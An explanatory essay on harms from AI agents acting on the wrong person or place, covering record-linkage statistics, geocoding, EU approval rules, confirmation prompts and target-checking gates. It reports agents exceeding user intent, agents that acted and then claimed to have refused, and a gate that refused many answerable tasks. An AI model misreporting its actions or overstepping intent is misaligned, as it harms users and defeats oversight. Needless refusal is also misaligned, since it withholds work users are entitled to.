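# Harms from AI agents acting on misidentified people and places

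## How an agent comes to act on the wrong person or place

An AI agent is a program, built around an AI model, that can take actions as well as write text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes agents as systems that pursue goals, which users often set in ordinary language, with the help of tools such as a memory, a web browser or a computer interface. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, defines an agent more briefly as an AI system with tools that let it take actions. Such a tool is a function the model can call, for instance to send an email, move money or edit a customer record. To call it, the model names the function and fills in its parameters, such as a recipient and an amount.

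Some of the parameters in a function call identify the target, which is the person, place, account, file or system that the action affects. An agent takes a wrong-entity action when it chooses the right function but fills in the wrong target, for example by emailing a different Alex or sending an ambulance to the wrong block.

When a chatbot confuses two people called Alex, it gives a wrong answer, which the reader may notice before it affects anything outside the conversation. If an agent with mailbox access makes the same mistake, it sends the message to the wrong Alex. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, call the chatbot's failure informational and the agent's operational. The distinction is a little blurry, because a dispatcher who reads a wrong address off a screen can send a crew there with no agent involved, although the dispatcher has a chance to check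 the address first.

Several researchers have tried to distinguish acting on the wrong target from taking the wrong action. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) distinguishes an agent that picks an irrelevant tool from one that picks the correct tool, a money transfer in its example, but gives it parameters that do not match the request. In *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents*, Suresh Babu and Indukuri (2026) define the failure as t = t\* and ê ≠ e\*, where t is the tool the agent chose, t\* is the right tool, ê is the target it chose, and e\* is the target the user meant. A test that checks only the tool will score this failure as a success. In their trial, agents that had to act without asking never chose the wrong tool, but they hit the wrong target in about a quarter of runs.

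### From a description to an action

An agent told to "email Alex about the launch" has to find candidates, choose a match and decide whether to go ahead before it sends the message. Errors can arise at each step, starting with the wording of the request.

A user's description is often too vague to identify the target. "Alex" may fit four people and "the launch" two projects, and the user does not notice because the meaning is obvious to them. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian give the example of "give Sarah a bonus", sent to a payroll tool that needs an employee identifier, an amount and a reason. The request omits all three, and if the agent fills them in anyway, it makes decisions the user never made. A description can also be wrong, with a misspelt surname or an outdated address, and then even a flawless search may find the wrong person.

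Next the agent searches contacts, recent threads or a staff directory and gets back a list of candidates, which may contain too many matches. Hohwald (2018), in *Advancing a Nationwide Patient Matching Strategy*, reported that a single Houston health system held 2,488 records under the name Maria Garcia, 231 of them with the same date of birth. Some are surely duplicates, but nobody can tell which from the name and date of birth alone. When patients share both details, staff guidance in Harris Health's *Verifying Patient Identification* requires a further identifier, such as a record number or an address.

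A list that lacks the right person is harder to spot. Patrick Grother of NIST, the US standards institute that tests face recognition software, is optimistic about the technology, but in *Face Recognition* (2026) he includes the person's presence in the database among the conditions for a successful search. If the person is missing, a search with no minimum score still puts somebody at the top. *Are You In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) treats determining whether the person is in the database as a separate problem that needs its own classifier. An address book has the same weakness. If the Alex in question is a new client nobody has added yet, the lookup returns the colleagues called Alex.

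The agent then picks one candidate, usually the one with the highest score, even if that candidate is a poor match. Grother distinguishes investigation from what he calls "lights out" identification. In an investigation, the system returns ranked candidates with no minimum score, because a human will review them. In "lights out" identification, the system itself identifies the person, and its owner sets a score threshold that a candidate must pass. An agent that runs an investigation-style search and takes the top result has neither a threshold nor a reviewer to guard against a bad match. Many ordinary lookups, including web searches, are investigation-style searches.

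The agent now has to decide whether the match is good enough for the action it is about to take. A match that is good enough for opening a document may be far too weak for deleting one. Often the agent makes no visible decision. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian point out that an agent that proceeds under doubt typically leaves no record of what it did not know, so there is no moment at which a person could have stepped in. They blame this partly on scoring, because on a common database test an agent that correctly guesses a missing record number gets the same score as one that checked.

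Finally, the agent calls the payroll system with an employee number, say 40417. The system confirms that 40417 exists, that the agent has permission and that the amount is a valid number. These checks would pass even if the number belonged to a different Sarah from the one the user meant.

Later steps rarely catch the mistake because choosing a match replaces a phrase that carried some doubt ("Sarah, probably the one in sales") with an identifier that carries none, and every later step uses the identifier. If the agent has chosen the wrong Sarah, it can look up her manager, draft a justification from her performance file and send her a note of congratulation without making an error in any of those steps. The details even seem to confirm one another, since they all come from one person's record. To expose the error, somebody needs independent evidence of identity, which means evidence that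 does not come from the record or system that produced the match.

People have made the same kind of mistake without an AI agent. After the Madrid train bombings of March 2004, Spanish authorities sent the FBI images of partial fingerprints from plastic bags that had held detonator caps. According to the FBI's *Statement on Brandon Mayfield Case* (2004), a computer search compared them with millions of known prints and produced a short list for a trained examiner. The FBI wrongly identified Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer. The Inspector General's 2006 review, excerpted in Forensic Resources' *Inspector General’s Report on the FBI Mayfield Error*, warned that so large a file and so powerful a search "can find a confusingly similar candidate print". A more powerful search of a larger file finds closer lookalikes, so a wrong candidate who reaches the examiner is more convincing than one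 picked by chance.

### False matches, missed matches and precision

The matching step consists of deciding whether two records, or a description and a record, refer to the same real person or thing. Statisticians have studied it for decades as record linkage. It can produce a false match, which treats two different people as one, or a missed match, which treats one person as two. Harron, Doidge and Goldstein (2020), in *Assessing data linkage quality in cohort studies*, give everyday causes of each. False matches arise when a system has assigned twins the same health service number, or when two members of a household share surname, gender and postcode. Misspelt names and house moves cause missed matches.

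Precision, the share of declared matches that are correct, is the measure that matters most to a person who has been matched. It can be very low even when the matching software is very accurate. Suppose the police compare a trace from a crime scene with a file of a million people, one of whom is guilty. The software always matches the guilty person, and it wrongly matches an innocent one only once in 100,000 comparisons. The search would still produce about ten false matches alongside the true one, so only about one match in eleven would be correct.

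| | Really the same person | Really different people |
|---|---|---|
| **Software declares a match** | True match: 1 | False match: about 10 |
| **Software declares no match** | Missed match: 0 | True non-match: about 999,989 |

Precision is the number of true matches divided by the number of declared matches, 1 / (1 + 10), or about 9%. Ten of the eleven people the software picks out are innocent, even though it correctly clears 99.999% of innocent people. A vendor could truthfully advertise the 99.999% figure. *Quality assessment in data linkage* (Doidge, Christen and Harron, 2021) explains that non-matches vastly outnumber matches in general, so the rate of correct rejections nearly always looks high and carries little information.

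Searching a large file greatly increases the risk of a false match. If an officer compares the trace with one suspect, whom other evidence has already singled out, the chance of a false match is one in 100,000. For a search of N people with a false match rate of f per comparison, NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* gives the chance of at least one false match as 1 − (1 − f)^N. With the numbers above, that chance is more than 99.99%, so almost every search implicates an innocent person. If the file held only 10,000 people, including the guilty one, precision would rise to about 91%. If it held a million people but included the guilty person only half the time, precision would fall below 5%.

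The arithmetic does not fit every system. NIST notes that a significant minority of face search algorithms do not make N separate comparisons, and that some adjust their scores so that a larger database does not produce more false matches. Real error rates also vary widely with the data. Using one false match rate for everybody is a simplification, because twins and siblings resemble each other far more than strangers do.

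Whoever runs the system can move the threshold to get fewer false matches but more missed ones, or the reverse. Doidge and colleagues suggest leaning towards missed matches when contacting people about a sensitive health condition, and towards false matches when tracing people who may have been exposed to an infection. An agent about to pay someone or report someone to the police looks much more like the first case. But leaning towards missed matches isn't a safe default for an agent that always takes the top record on a list. If a misspelling excludes the right record, the agent takes the next-best one, which is a false match.

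Better self-checking cannot remove the uncertainty either. Doidge and colleagues observe that any process that could establish with certainty which links are correct would already be part of the linkage.

### Coordinates, addresses and doors

An agent can misidentify a place in the same way. A phone supplies coordinates, software converts them into a street address (reverse geocoding), and someone then has to find the right door at that address.

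An agent that converts coordinates into an address may get the address of something nearby instead. Nominatim is the search service for OpenStreetMap, a free world map that volunteers maintain. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that a reverse lookup finds the closest object on the map and returns that object's address, which people often mistake for the address of the point itself. Nominatim's *Reverse Geocoding* warns that in a dense city, the closest object may belong to a completely different street. The lookup returns exactly one result, or an error where the map has no data, so an agent that relies on it never sees the next-closest object.

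Google's reverse geocoding service returns several addresses for a single point. An example in Google's *Reverse geocoding (address lookup) request and response* starts from a point in Brooklyn and returns 277 Bedford Avenue, then 279 Bedford Avenue, and further down the list a stretch of the street, the neighbourhood, the city and the United States, all of which count as addresses. The coordinates listed for number 277 are about 14 metres from the point in the query. Number 277 may well be the right building, but a program that keeps only the first result loses the only sign that number 279 was also a candidate. Google also labels each result to show whether the location is accurate to the rooftop or estimated by interpolating between two known points, such as road junctions. Without that label, a program can't tell an estimated address from a precise one.

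A correct street address can identify a building without identifying the flat, so a crew may still knock at the wrong home. Google treats a flat as a separate level below the building, and latitude and longitude cannot distinguish the third floor from the ninth.

### What makes an action irreversible

How much a misidentification matters depends on whether the action that follows can be undone. An action is irreversible when nobody can fully undo its effect with reasonable effort or expense. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian list deleted records, submitted forms, sent messages and committed payments as actions that are difficult or impossible to reverse, and add that an early one can limit which corrections are possible later.

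The type of action is only a rough guide to whether a mistake can be undone. A deleted file can be restored only if there is a backup. A bank may recover a mistaken transfer within the hour but fail once the recipient has spent the money. An ambulance sent to the wrong block can drive on to the right one, but it can't recover the lost minutes. Suresh Babu and Indukuri rate reading as low risk, drafting as medium, sending and updating as high, and deleting, cancelling and closing as critical. This is a sensible ranking of severity in office work but a less reliable one of reversibility, since an assistant can often rebook a cancelled meeting, while nobody can take back a confidential email once a stranger has read it.

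Irreversible actions seem to be a small share of what agents do. Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls by agents running on its models and judged that 0.8%, or about 8,000, were irreversible, such as emailing a customer. It also judged that 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. The data end in early 2026, Claude classified the calls, and nearly half of them were software engineering, so the 0.8% figure is weak evidence about agents that handle payments or emergency calls.

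There are four main views on what should happen before an agent takes an action that has a real effect on someone. The first is that a person should approve each such action. The second is that software should check the target, and stop or ask when the target is uncertain. The third, stricter view is that nobody should act on a match until independent evidence supports it and the person affected has been notified. The fourth is that agents should act quickly and correct mistakes afterwards, because waiting also hurts people.

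## The case for a person approving each consequential action

The case for having a person approve each consequential action, meaning any action with a real effect on someone, starts with the fact that the person may know things the agent can't look up. Suppose a manager asks an agent to give Sarah a bonus, and the agent enters the wrong Sarah's employee number. The payroll system can't detect the mistake, but the manager would notice it at once. The manager knows which Sarah closed the big sale, and may never have written it down anywhere the agent could search.

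The manager can also answer for the payment. An employer can discipline him, a court may hold him liable, and the Sarah who wasn't paid can ask him what happened. None of these measures works on an agent. Because the manager will have to explain any mistake, he has a reason to check carefully, and requiring his approval makes him check while the payment can still be stopped in seconds.

This inside knowledge is more useful for some targets than for others. When a user writes "email Alex", the right Alex is whoever the user has in mind, so nobody is better placed to judge. When software matches a face on security footage to a driving licence, the right answer depends on who stood in front of the camera, and the officer who reviews the match usually wasn't there. The officer may still know something useful, such as that the man on the licence was in prison that day, but an officer who knows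 only what the software displays can only review the same evidence again.

Newer models do not obviously need less supervision. The *GPT-5.6 System Card*, OpenAI's safety report on a since-superseded model, reports that in coding tasks GPT-5.6 was more inclined than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended.

### Barring an action or asking first

In the strict version of this view, an agent is never given the power to take certain actions. An agent with no access to a bank account cannot pay the wrong person, even if it misidentifies the recipient, and this protection does not depend on anyone noticing the mistake. In the milder version, the agent finds the target and prepares the action, and a person approves or rejects it.

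OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) describes Operator, an early agent that used a web browser for its user. OpenAI sorted the agent's actions by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse them. Operator had to ask the user for approval before completing a purchase, sending an email or deleting a calendar event, and it had to refuse stock trades and banking transactions.

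However, OpenAI enforced such bans largely by training the model to refuse, which is weaker protection than withholding a password. Operator refused 94% of the high-risk tasks in an artificial test set. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that Operator's successor refused 89% of high-stakes financial tasks, such as transfers between accounts. In a test of completing financial transactions, the same agent asked for confirmation every time. The two tests used different tasks, so the rates aren't strictly comparable, but on these figures the agent followed the confirmation rule more reliably than the ban. A dependable ban has to be enforced outside the model, for example by giving the agent an account without payment rights or blocking certain websites. eWeek's *Claude-for-Chrome Pilot* reported that Anthropic blocked its browser agent from all financial services sites during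 the pilot.

Barring the agent from an action altogether also has drawbacks. If the agent isn't allowed to send a payment, a person has to send it by hand and may pick the wrong Sarah from the same list. A bar seems most reasonable when the action is rare, a mistake would be severe, and doing the job by hand takes little time, as with closing a customer's account.

Approval takes less effort per action but applies to more actions. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of tool calls are irreversible. If that rate held everywhere, requiring approval only for irreversible calls would produce about eight requests per thousand calls, which seems manageable. Requiring it for all consequential actions would produce more, because many of them are reversible. Somebody also has to decide in advance which calls need approval.

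### Two legal rules

Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act requires human approval before an organisation acts on a match from a remote biometric identification system, which identifies people at a distance by, for example, comparing their faces with a database. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, two or more people who are competent, trained and authorised to do so must first check the match separately and confirm it. A recital, one of the explanatory passages that precede the Act's articles, justifies the rule by the serious consequences of an incorrect match for the person concerned. In the version that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, the recital also allows one of the two people to be the system's operator and both to work for the same organisation. The article does not require them to consult evidence beyond what the system displays.

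The rule has a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can deprive someone of their liberty. In these areas, the two-person check does not apply if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Police still face a weaker limit when they search recorded footage. Under Article 26(10), as reprinted by myctrl.tools, they may not base a decision with an adverse legal effect solely on the system's output, though one officer's review might satisfy this requirement.

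The two-person rule does not cover systems that only confirm a claimed identity, such as a gate comparing a traveller with her own passport, according to the extract in Statewatch's *Annex I*. This exclusion makes some sense, because a single comparison carries much less risk of a false match than a search.

No organisation has to follow Article 14(5) yet. The rules for this class of system begin to apply on 2 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the date from 2 August 2026, as National Law Review reported.

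Even then, the rule will not apply to an agent that emails the wrong Alex or pays the wrong Sarah, because it covers only biometric matches. For other systems the Act classes as high-risk, Article 14 requires that overseers be able to interpret the output, override it and stop the system, but it does not require anyone to approve each action.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers far more kinds of decision. According to The DPO Centre's *Article 22*, people have a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An automatic refusal of credit because of another person's debts could qualify, but a misdirected email probably would not. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it with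 suitable safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented.

For decisions based on a contract or consent, the organisation must at least let the person affected obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision, according to the text reprinted by DATUREX, a German data protection firm. These safeguards can come after the decision, so an organisation relying on either exception can let software act first and involve a human reviewer only when someone complains. If the action is irreversible, that review comes too late to prevent the harm.

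Article 22 also leaves out software that only advises a human decision-maker, so its reach depends on what counts as a human decision. British law now treats a decision as solely automated if it lacks "meaningful human involvement" (Mishcon de Reya, *Art. 22A GDPR Automated processing and significant decisions*). Chambers and Partners' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* interprets this to mean that a person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it. A clerk who clicks "approve" without any power to refuse would not meet that standard. In a draft assessment of May 2026, the ICO (2026), Britain's data protection regulator, noted evidence that organisations apply the standard inconsistently.

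Lawmakers have loosened this rule or tried to. Britain replaced its version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026, moving from a general ban with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system with safeguards, as Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. The European Commission proposed a change to the EU's version in November 2025, and EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that it would abandon the prohibition. The member states' first compromise draft seems to have dropped the change, and EDRi welcomed this in *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The member states settled their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, but the European Parliament had not yet adopted one, according to Rijo (2026) in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*. For now, the EU's Article 22 remains unchanged.

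### When current agents ask, and what they show

Most people who use an agent for errands will encounter the developer's approval rules long before a legal one. OpenAI developed its rules for Operator from a small trial in which staff ran the agent without safeguards on 100 tasks of the kind they expected from users, such as shopping and managing email. They found 13 errors. Eight were reversible within minutes. The other five were harder to reverse or possibly severe, and they included an email to the wrong recipient and a medication reminder set for the wrong date.

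OpenAI trained Operator to ask the user for confirmation before any action that changes something outside the conversation, and estimated that these confirmations cut the risk from mistakes by about 90%. On 607 test tasks, Operator asked in 92% of the cases where it should have. Neither figure measures how often users spotted an error when asked. The two figures are so close that the 90% estimate may assume that users always do.

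ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, asked for approval in 91% of relevant cases, a figure OpenAI considers an underestimate. It asked in at least 99.9% of cases involving payments, high-stakes messages or changes to permissions. On sensitive sites such as email, it also pauses whenever the user stops watching. However, AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*, an outside record of the product's features, reports that the agent can in some cases go ahead when it asks for feedback and gets none.

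Anthropic's browser agent, Claude in Chrome, can ask the user to approve a whole plan at once. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, Claude then works alone within the plan but checks again before sensitive steps such as downloading a file. The guide bars Claude from making purchases and from permanently deleting files. But Anthropic's product page, *Claude in Chrome*, describes purchases as waiting for the user's approval, and elsewhere Anthropic lists permanent deletion among the actions that need explicit permission. The company may have changed its rules between versions, but a user who reads only one of these pages could easily be wrong about what the agent will do.

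Anthropic has also made requests for approval less routine. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, one of the agent's panels now starts in a mode called "Automatically approve", in which Claude screens its own actions and pauses only when something needs the user. People who want to review every action have to switch modes. The screening looks for problems such as data leaks and hidden instructions on a web page that try to hijack the agent, according to a later version of Anthropic's permissions guide. A bonus for the wrong Sarah involves no attacker, so the screening may treat it as safe.

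When an agent does ask, it typically shows the user the action it has prepared. In one of OpenAI's examples, the agent shows an email draft and asks whether to send it. In another, it shows a set of selected emails and asks whether to delete them. Both prompts let the user check the wording and the apparent target, but neither lists other targets the agent might have chosen. A user with two contacts called Alex Chen would see "Alex Chen" in the address line, as expected, even if the agent had picked the wrong one.

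### What an approver needs to see

To judge whether an agent has identified the right person or place, an approver needs to know which other candidates came close, where each record came from and how old it is, and why the agent chose one. For example, if a manager asks for a £500 bonus for "Sarah in sales" and the company employs two people called Sarah Lewis, the approver needs to know about both.

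| | Sarah Lewis, no. 40417 (agent's choice) | Sarah Lewis, no. 40471 |
|---|---|---|
| **Job** | Sales, Leeds | Sales, Bristol |
| **Source and date of record** | Payroll file, two years old | Staff directory, last week |
| **Reason for match** | Name and department | Name, department, and a message from the manager on Tuesday about a sale she closed |

The manager would probably approve a prompt reading "Pay £500 to Sarah Lewis, Sales?" With the table in front of him, he can see that there is a choice to make and that the agent has made it badly. The dates matter because the Leeds Sarah may have changed departments since someone last updated the payroll file.

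The approval prompt should explain the match with facts the approver can check. A bare score such as "97% match" is much less useful, especially if the prompt leaves out how many records the agent searched. The prompt also needs a "none of these" button, because without one, a manager shown two Sarahs will have to pick one even if both are wrong.

Approval prompts should also show close alternatives for places. A dispatcher should see 279 Bedford Avenue alongside number 277, with a note if either address is only an estimate. More detail takes longer to read, so the prompt should stay short when no other candidate is a close match, though the agent then has to decide what counts as close.

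### Whether approval becomes a formality

Critics reply that people stop reading the requests they approve. If one request in 500 names the wrong target and a user approves ten a day, the user will see a wrong one about every 50 working days, after hundreds of correct ones. More accurate agents make this worse, and an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, describes an accuracy-trust paradox in which accuracy increases trust and people who trust automation more are less likely to notice when it fails. The essay faults Article 14 of the Act for not seriously addressing the problem, although the article does require that overseers be able to remain aware of their tendency to over-rely on a system.

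If the critics are right, responsibility becomes an argument against approval. A person who clicks through 500 prompts takes the blame for a choice they never really made, while the organisation can say that a human approved it.

Defenders of approval blame the design of the prompt. If it shows only one name, the user has nothing to compare, so clicking "yes" is reasonable. They would ask less often, show the other possible matches, and have the user choose between two Sarahs instead of confirming one. They would also choose approvers more carefully. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, reports the view of people who work on AI governance that oversight depends on a person with enough understanding, training and authority to question the system. Asking less often creates a problem for this view, because software then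 has to decide which actions a person sees.

A regulator could check for a prompt and two signatures without learning whether either signatory would have caught a mistake. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) contrasts such checklists with experiments that measure whether oversight works, which cost far more. An experiment could also test whether reviewers miss errors because of poor design or repetition, by planting wrong matches among correct ones and varying what the reviewers see. Showing them the other possible matches should help them catch many more of the planted errors if the cause is poor design, but should help much less if it is repetition. Existing trials of human reviewers provide some evidence about which cause is at work.

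## The case for software that checks the target and stops when unsure

If people stop reading approval prompts because almost all of them are correct, one remedy is for software to check the target of every action and stop to ask a person only when the target is in real doubt. A manager awarding bonuses would get no question about an employee with a unique name, but if two employees were named Sarah Lewis, the software would show him both and ask which one he meant.

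Supporters of this view also think software is better suited than people to the routine part of the work, because it applies the same rule to the five-hundredth payment as to the first. The difficulty is separating clear targets from doubtful ones, a problem statisticians were working on long before AI agents existed.

### Scoring a match

The standard method for deciding which records in two large files belong to the same people dates from 1969, when Fellegi and Sunter published *Theory for Record Linkage*. Their rule classifies each pair of records as a match, a non-match or a "possible link", which a person has to review.

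For each field, such as surname, the method uses two probabilities. The first, m, is the chance that the field agrees when both records belong to the same person, which is below 100% because people misspell names and move house. The second, u, is the chance that the field agrees when the records belong to different people. A field that agrees adds log₂(m / u) points to the pair's total weight, and a field that disagrees adds log₂((1 − m) / (1 − u)) points, which is normally a negative number. Each extra point doubles the odds that the two records belong to one person.

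*Estimating parameters for probabilistic linkage of privacy-preserved datasets* (Brown, Randall and colleagues, 2017) gives values of m and u for hospital admissions in New South Wales. Surnames agreed in 99.16% of record pairs that belonged to one patient and in 0.05% of pairs that did not. Agreement is therefore nearly 2,000 times more likely when both records belong to the same patient, so a matching surname adds 11 points (2^11 = 2,048) and a differing one subtracts 7. Using the paper's figures for day, month and year together, a matching birth date adds 15 points and a differing one subtracts 7. A matching postcode adds 8 and a differing one subtracts 4.

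Suppose the software accepts pairs above 20 points as matches, rejects those below 10, and leaves the rest to a person.

| Two records | Surname | Birth date | Postcode | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One patient, nothing changed | +11 | +15 | +8 | 34 | Match |
| One patient, who moved house | +11 | +15 | −4 | 22 | Match |
| One patient, who changed surname | −7 | +15 | +8 | 16 | Human review |
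| Two relatives at one address | +11 | −7 | +8 | 12 | Human review |
| One patient, who changed surname and moved | −7 | +15 | −4 | 4 | Non-match (a missed match) |

The thresholds of 20 and 10 are only illustrative. An operator who followed Fellegi and Sunter would first decide which error rates to tolerate. *Validation of the Medicare-Enhanced Laboratory and Demographics (MELD™) Dataset*, a 2026 paper on American health records that still uses their rule, allows a false-match rate of up to 0.5% and a missed-match rate of up to 5%. The operator would then rank every possible pattern of agreement by weight. Working down from the top, they would count patterns as matches until one more would break the limit on false matches, then work up from the bottom, counting patterns as non-matches until one more would break the limit on missed matches. A person would review the rest.

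Fellegi and Sunter proved that no other rule with the same error rates sends fewer pairs to review. They cared about this because review by hand is expensive, and they considered linkage "of doubtful utility" unless the share of undecided pairs is small. Keeping it small can save a lot of work. Slides in Eustat's *Record Linkage* compare an operation that 3,000 clerks did by hand, with 5% false matches, to one from 1990. In the 1990 operation, computers made 75% of the matches, 200 clerks handled the rest, and the false-match rate was 0.2%.

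Whether a total of 22 is decisive depends on how many records the software searched. *(Almost) all of entity resolution* (Binette and Steorts, 2022) shows how to turn a weight into a probability by combining it with the chance of a match before any comparison. If one record in a million is the right one, that starting chance subtracts about 20 points. A total of 20 then means roughly even odds, and the patient who moved house is a match at odds of only three or four to one. Each doubling of the file subtracts another point.

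The sums also assume that, among different people, a match in one field is independent of a match in another. Sayers, Ben-Shlomo and colleagues (2015) point out in *Probabilistic record linkage* that this often fails, since records with the same postcode are more likely to share a street name. It also fails for families, so twins who live together would score 34, the same as if they were one person.

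Better weights can help distinguish some lookalikes. Fellegi and Sunter gave rarer surnames more weight. In a small example by Sayers and colleagues, each file has seven Smiths and three Sayerses, and agreement on Sayers is three times as strong as agreement on Smith. Telling the twins apart still requires another field, such as a first name.

People often set the thresholds by looking at samples. Binette and Steorts report that the theory's error rates do not hold in real use, and that staff who matched the 1990 US census with a follow-up survey chose their thresholds by "eyeballing" lists of candidate pairs. In *Probabilistic linking to enhance deterministic algorithms and reduce linkage errors*, a study of English hospital records, researchers tried thresholds of 10, 20 and 30 and settled on 21.5 after checking the results by hand.

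### A gate between the agent and its tools

An agent usually needs exactly one target, but Fellegi and Sunter's rule judges each pair of records separately, so it could accept both Sarah Lewises as matches for "Sarah in sales". Suresh Babu and Indukuri propose a gate that also compares the candidates with one another.

The gate comes into play after the agent has chosen a tool and before it uses it. Each tool has a list of the targets it requires. Sending an email requires a recipient, for example, while a thread and an attachment are optional. For "email Alex about the launch", the software retrieves everyone whom "Alex" might plausibly mean. It gives each candidate a score between 0 and 1, and clears the best one only if

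s₁ > τ and s₁ − s₂ > δ,

where s₁ is the best score, s₂ is the runner-up's score, τ is the minimum score and δ is the minimum lead.

Suppose the minimum score is 0.8 and the minimum lead is 0.2. If Alex Chen scores 0.92 and Alex Kumar 0.30, the email goes to Chen. If Kumar scores 0.85 instead, the two are too close and the agent has to ask. It also has to ask if Chen comes first with 0.50 and nobody else scores above 0.10. A large lead isn't enough in that case, because the right Alex may be missing from the address book.

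The software also records its evidence for the choice, such as an email address or a recent exchange, so that someone can later check why the agent picked this Alex. If a required target fails either test, the agent does not act. It uses details from the records to ask the user a question, such as whether they mean Alex Chen on the launch team or Alex Kumar in customer success.

### How much the gate refuses

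Suresh Babu and Indukuri tested the idea on 60 tasks involving email, calendars, documents, customer records and issue trackers. Five models attempted every task with six methods, for 1,800 runs in total. Four methods required the agent to act, and two let it stop and ask. The agent did not use the wrong tool in any run.

| Method | Right target | Wrong target | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent acts directly | 74.0% | 26.0% | 0% |
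| Agent sees a list of candidates, then must act | 74.0% | 26.0% | 0% |
| Gate with minimum score and lead | 31.7% | 0% | 68.3% |
| Stricter gate that also requires recorded evidence | 26.0% | 0% | 74.0% |

Only the gates eliminated wrong targets. The two methods missing from the table narrowed the agent's choice of tools, but still left it with the wrong target in 24.0% and 25.7% of runs.

An agent that answered every request with a question would also have eliminated actions on the wrong target, so it matters which requests the gate refused. In 8.3% of runs, the target could not be determined, such as when the agent was told to delete the old launch plan and there were several. Asking was the only sensible response to these. But the gate also refused a further 60% of all runs, where the available information did identify the right target. It completed only about a third of the answerable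 tasks, while the agent that acted directly got about four-fifths right.

Suresh Babu and Indukuri nonetheless report that the gate's over-clarification rate, the rate at which it asked needless questions, was zero. They counted a question as needless only on tasks they had labelled unambiguous, where just one candidate plausibly fitted. If there were two Alexes and the context made clear which one the user meant, asking which Alex never counted as needless. The zero therefore means only that the gate lets a request through when nothing else resembles the target. Most of the refusals concerned lookalikes that a careful assistant could have ruled out.

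Some of those refusals came on tasks where the agents without a gate never chose the wrong target. These tasks involved several versions of a document, similar customer accounts or near-duplicate records. The published percentages imply that at least 75 of the gate's 300 runs were refusals on such tasks. Thirteen of the 60 tasks accounted for 65 of the 78 wrong targets that the direct agent chose. These 13 either required picking the right calendar event or had no recoverable target. All five models failed every calendar task, so those tasks may have been unusually hard, or the answer key may be debatable.

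Overall, the gate stopped to ask a question about 2.6 times for each wrong-entity action it prevented. Most people would accept that many questions before an agent deletes a customer's account, but few would before it opens a document. In an emergency, even one question may take too long. Lookalikes are probably rarer in an ordinary office than in a test built around them, so preventing each error there could require many more questions.

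In some ways, the trial also makes the gate look worse than it would in real use. Nobody answered the agent's questions, so every question counted as an unfinished task. A real user would reply "Kumar" and the email would go out. The gate also relied on prompt instructions to compare the candidates and hold back if the evidence was weak, rather than on adjustable numerical thresholds, so the 68.3% reflects one set of instructions and might fall a good deal with another. A method that leaves two-thirds of cases undecided is of doubtful utility by Fellegi and Sunter's standard, but they had in mind clerks who would have to investigate each case, whereas a user generally knows which Alex he meant.

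### Whether models stop without a gate

A gate would be unnecessary if models reliably abstained, meaning that they declined to act or asked a question when the target or some other condition was uncertain. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models with 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated software environments. In each pair, one task is sound and the other has a single change that makes it wrong to go ahead, such as a missing detail or a contradiction between two records. A model passes a pair only if it carries out the sound task and declines or asks on the flawed one. A model that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and random guessing scores at most 25%.

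Liu and colleagues scored each run by checking the log for actions that changed something and having another AI model judge whether the agent's final message amounted to a refusal or a question. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs, and the average was 45.7%. On average, models completed 80.6% of the sound tasks but stopped on only 59.1% of the flawed ones.

Companies have since released stronger models, and some may do better. But models that were better at completing tasks were not reliably better at stopping. Over successive generations, Claude and Gemini models improved at stopping, while GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at completing tasks but worse at stopping.

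Models passed only 28% of task pairs involving conflicting evidence, the lowest rate of the eight categories. This kind of evidence could expose a wrong target. In one task, a document's own data dated it to 2024, but an official registry listed the approved version as 2025. The agent should have raised the discrepancy before writing a briefing. Among flawed tasks where the problem emerged only during the work, 74% of failures happened after the model had received the result that revealed the problem.

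Models were no more careful when an action would change something. They stopped on 58.5% of flawed tasks that involved making a change, compared with 61.8% of those that only called for information. Seven models cancelled a flight before noticing that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. In 115 runs, a model acted and then claimed to have refused, which is worse than an open mistake because the user has no reason to check.

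Each model had one attempt at each task, so differences of a few points between models mean little. Liu and colleagues did not test people, so it is unknown how well a careful human assistant would have scored. Still, a company that relied on these models to stop by themselves would have seen them go wrong on about two in five of the flawed tasks.

### Why the stop should not depend on the model

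Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian argue that models keep going instead of stopping because people have rewarded them for it, a tendency they call compliance bias. The people who rate answers during training tend to prefer confident ones that finish the job. Companies then track the share of tasks their agents complete, which makes an agent that asks questions look worse. Some web benchmarks also discourage stopping by giving an agent that declines a task a score of zero, the same as one that leaks the user's credit card. If right, this explanation would account for the models in *AgentAbstain* that got better at finishing tasks without getting better at stopping.

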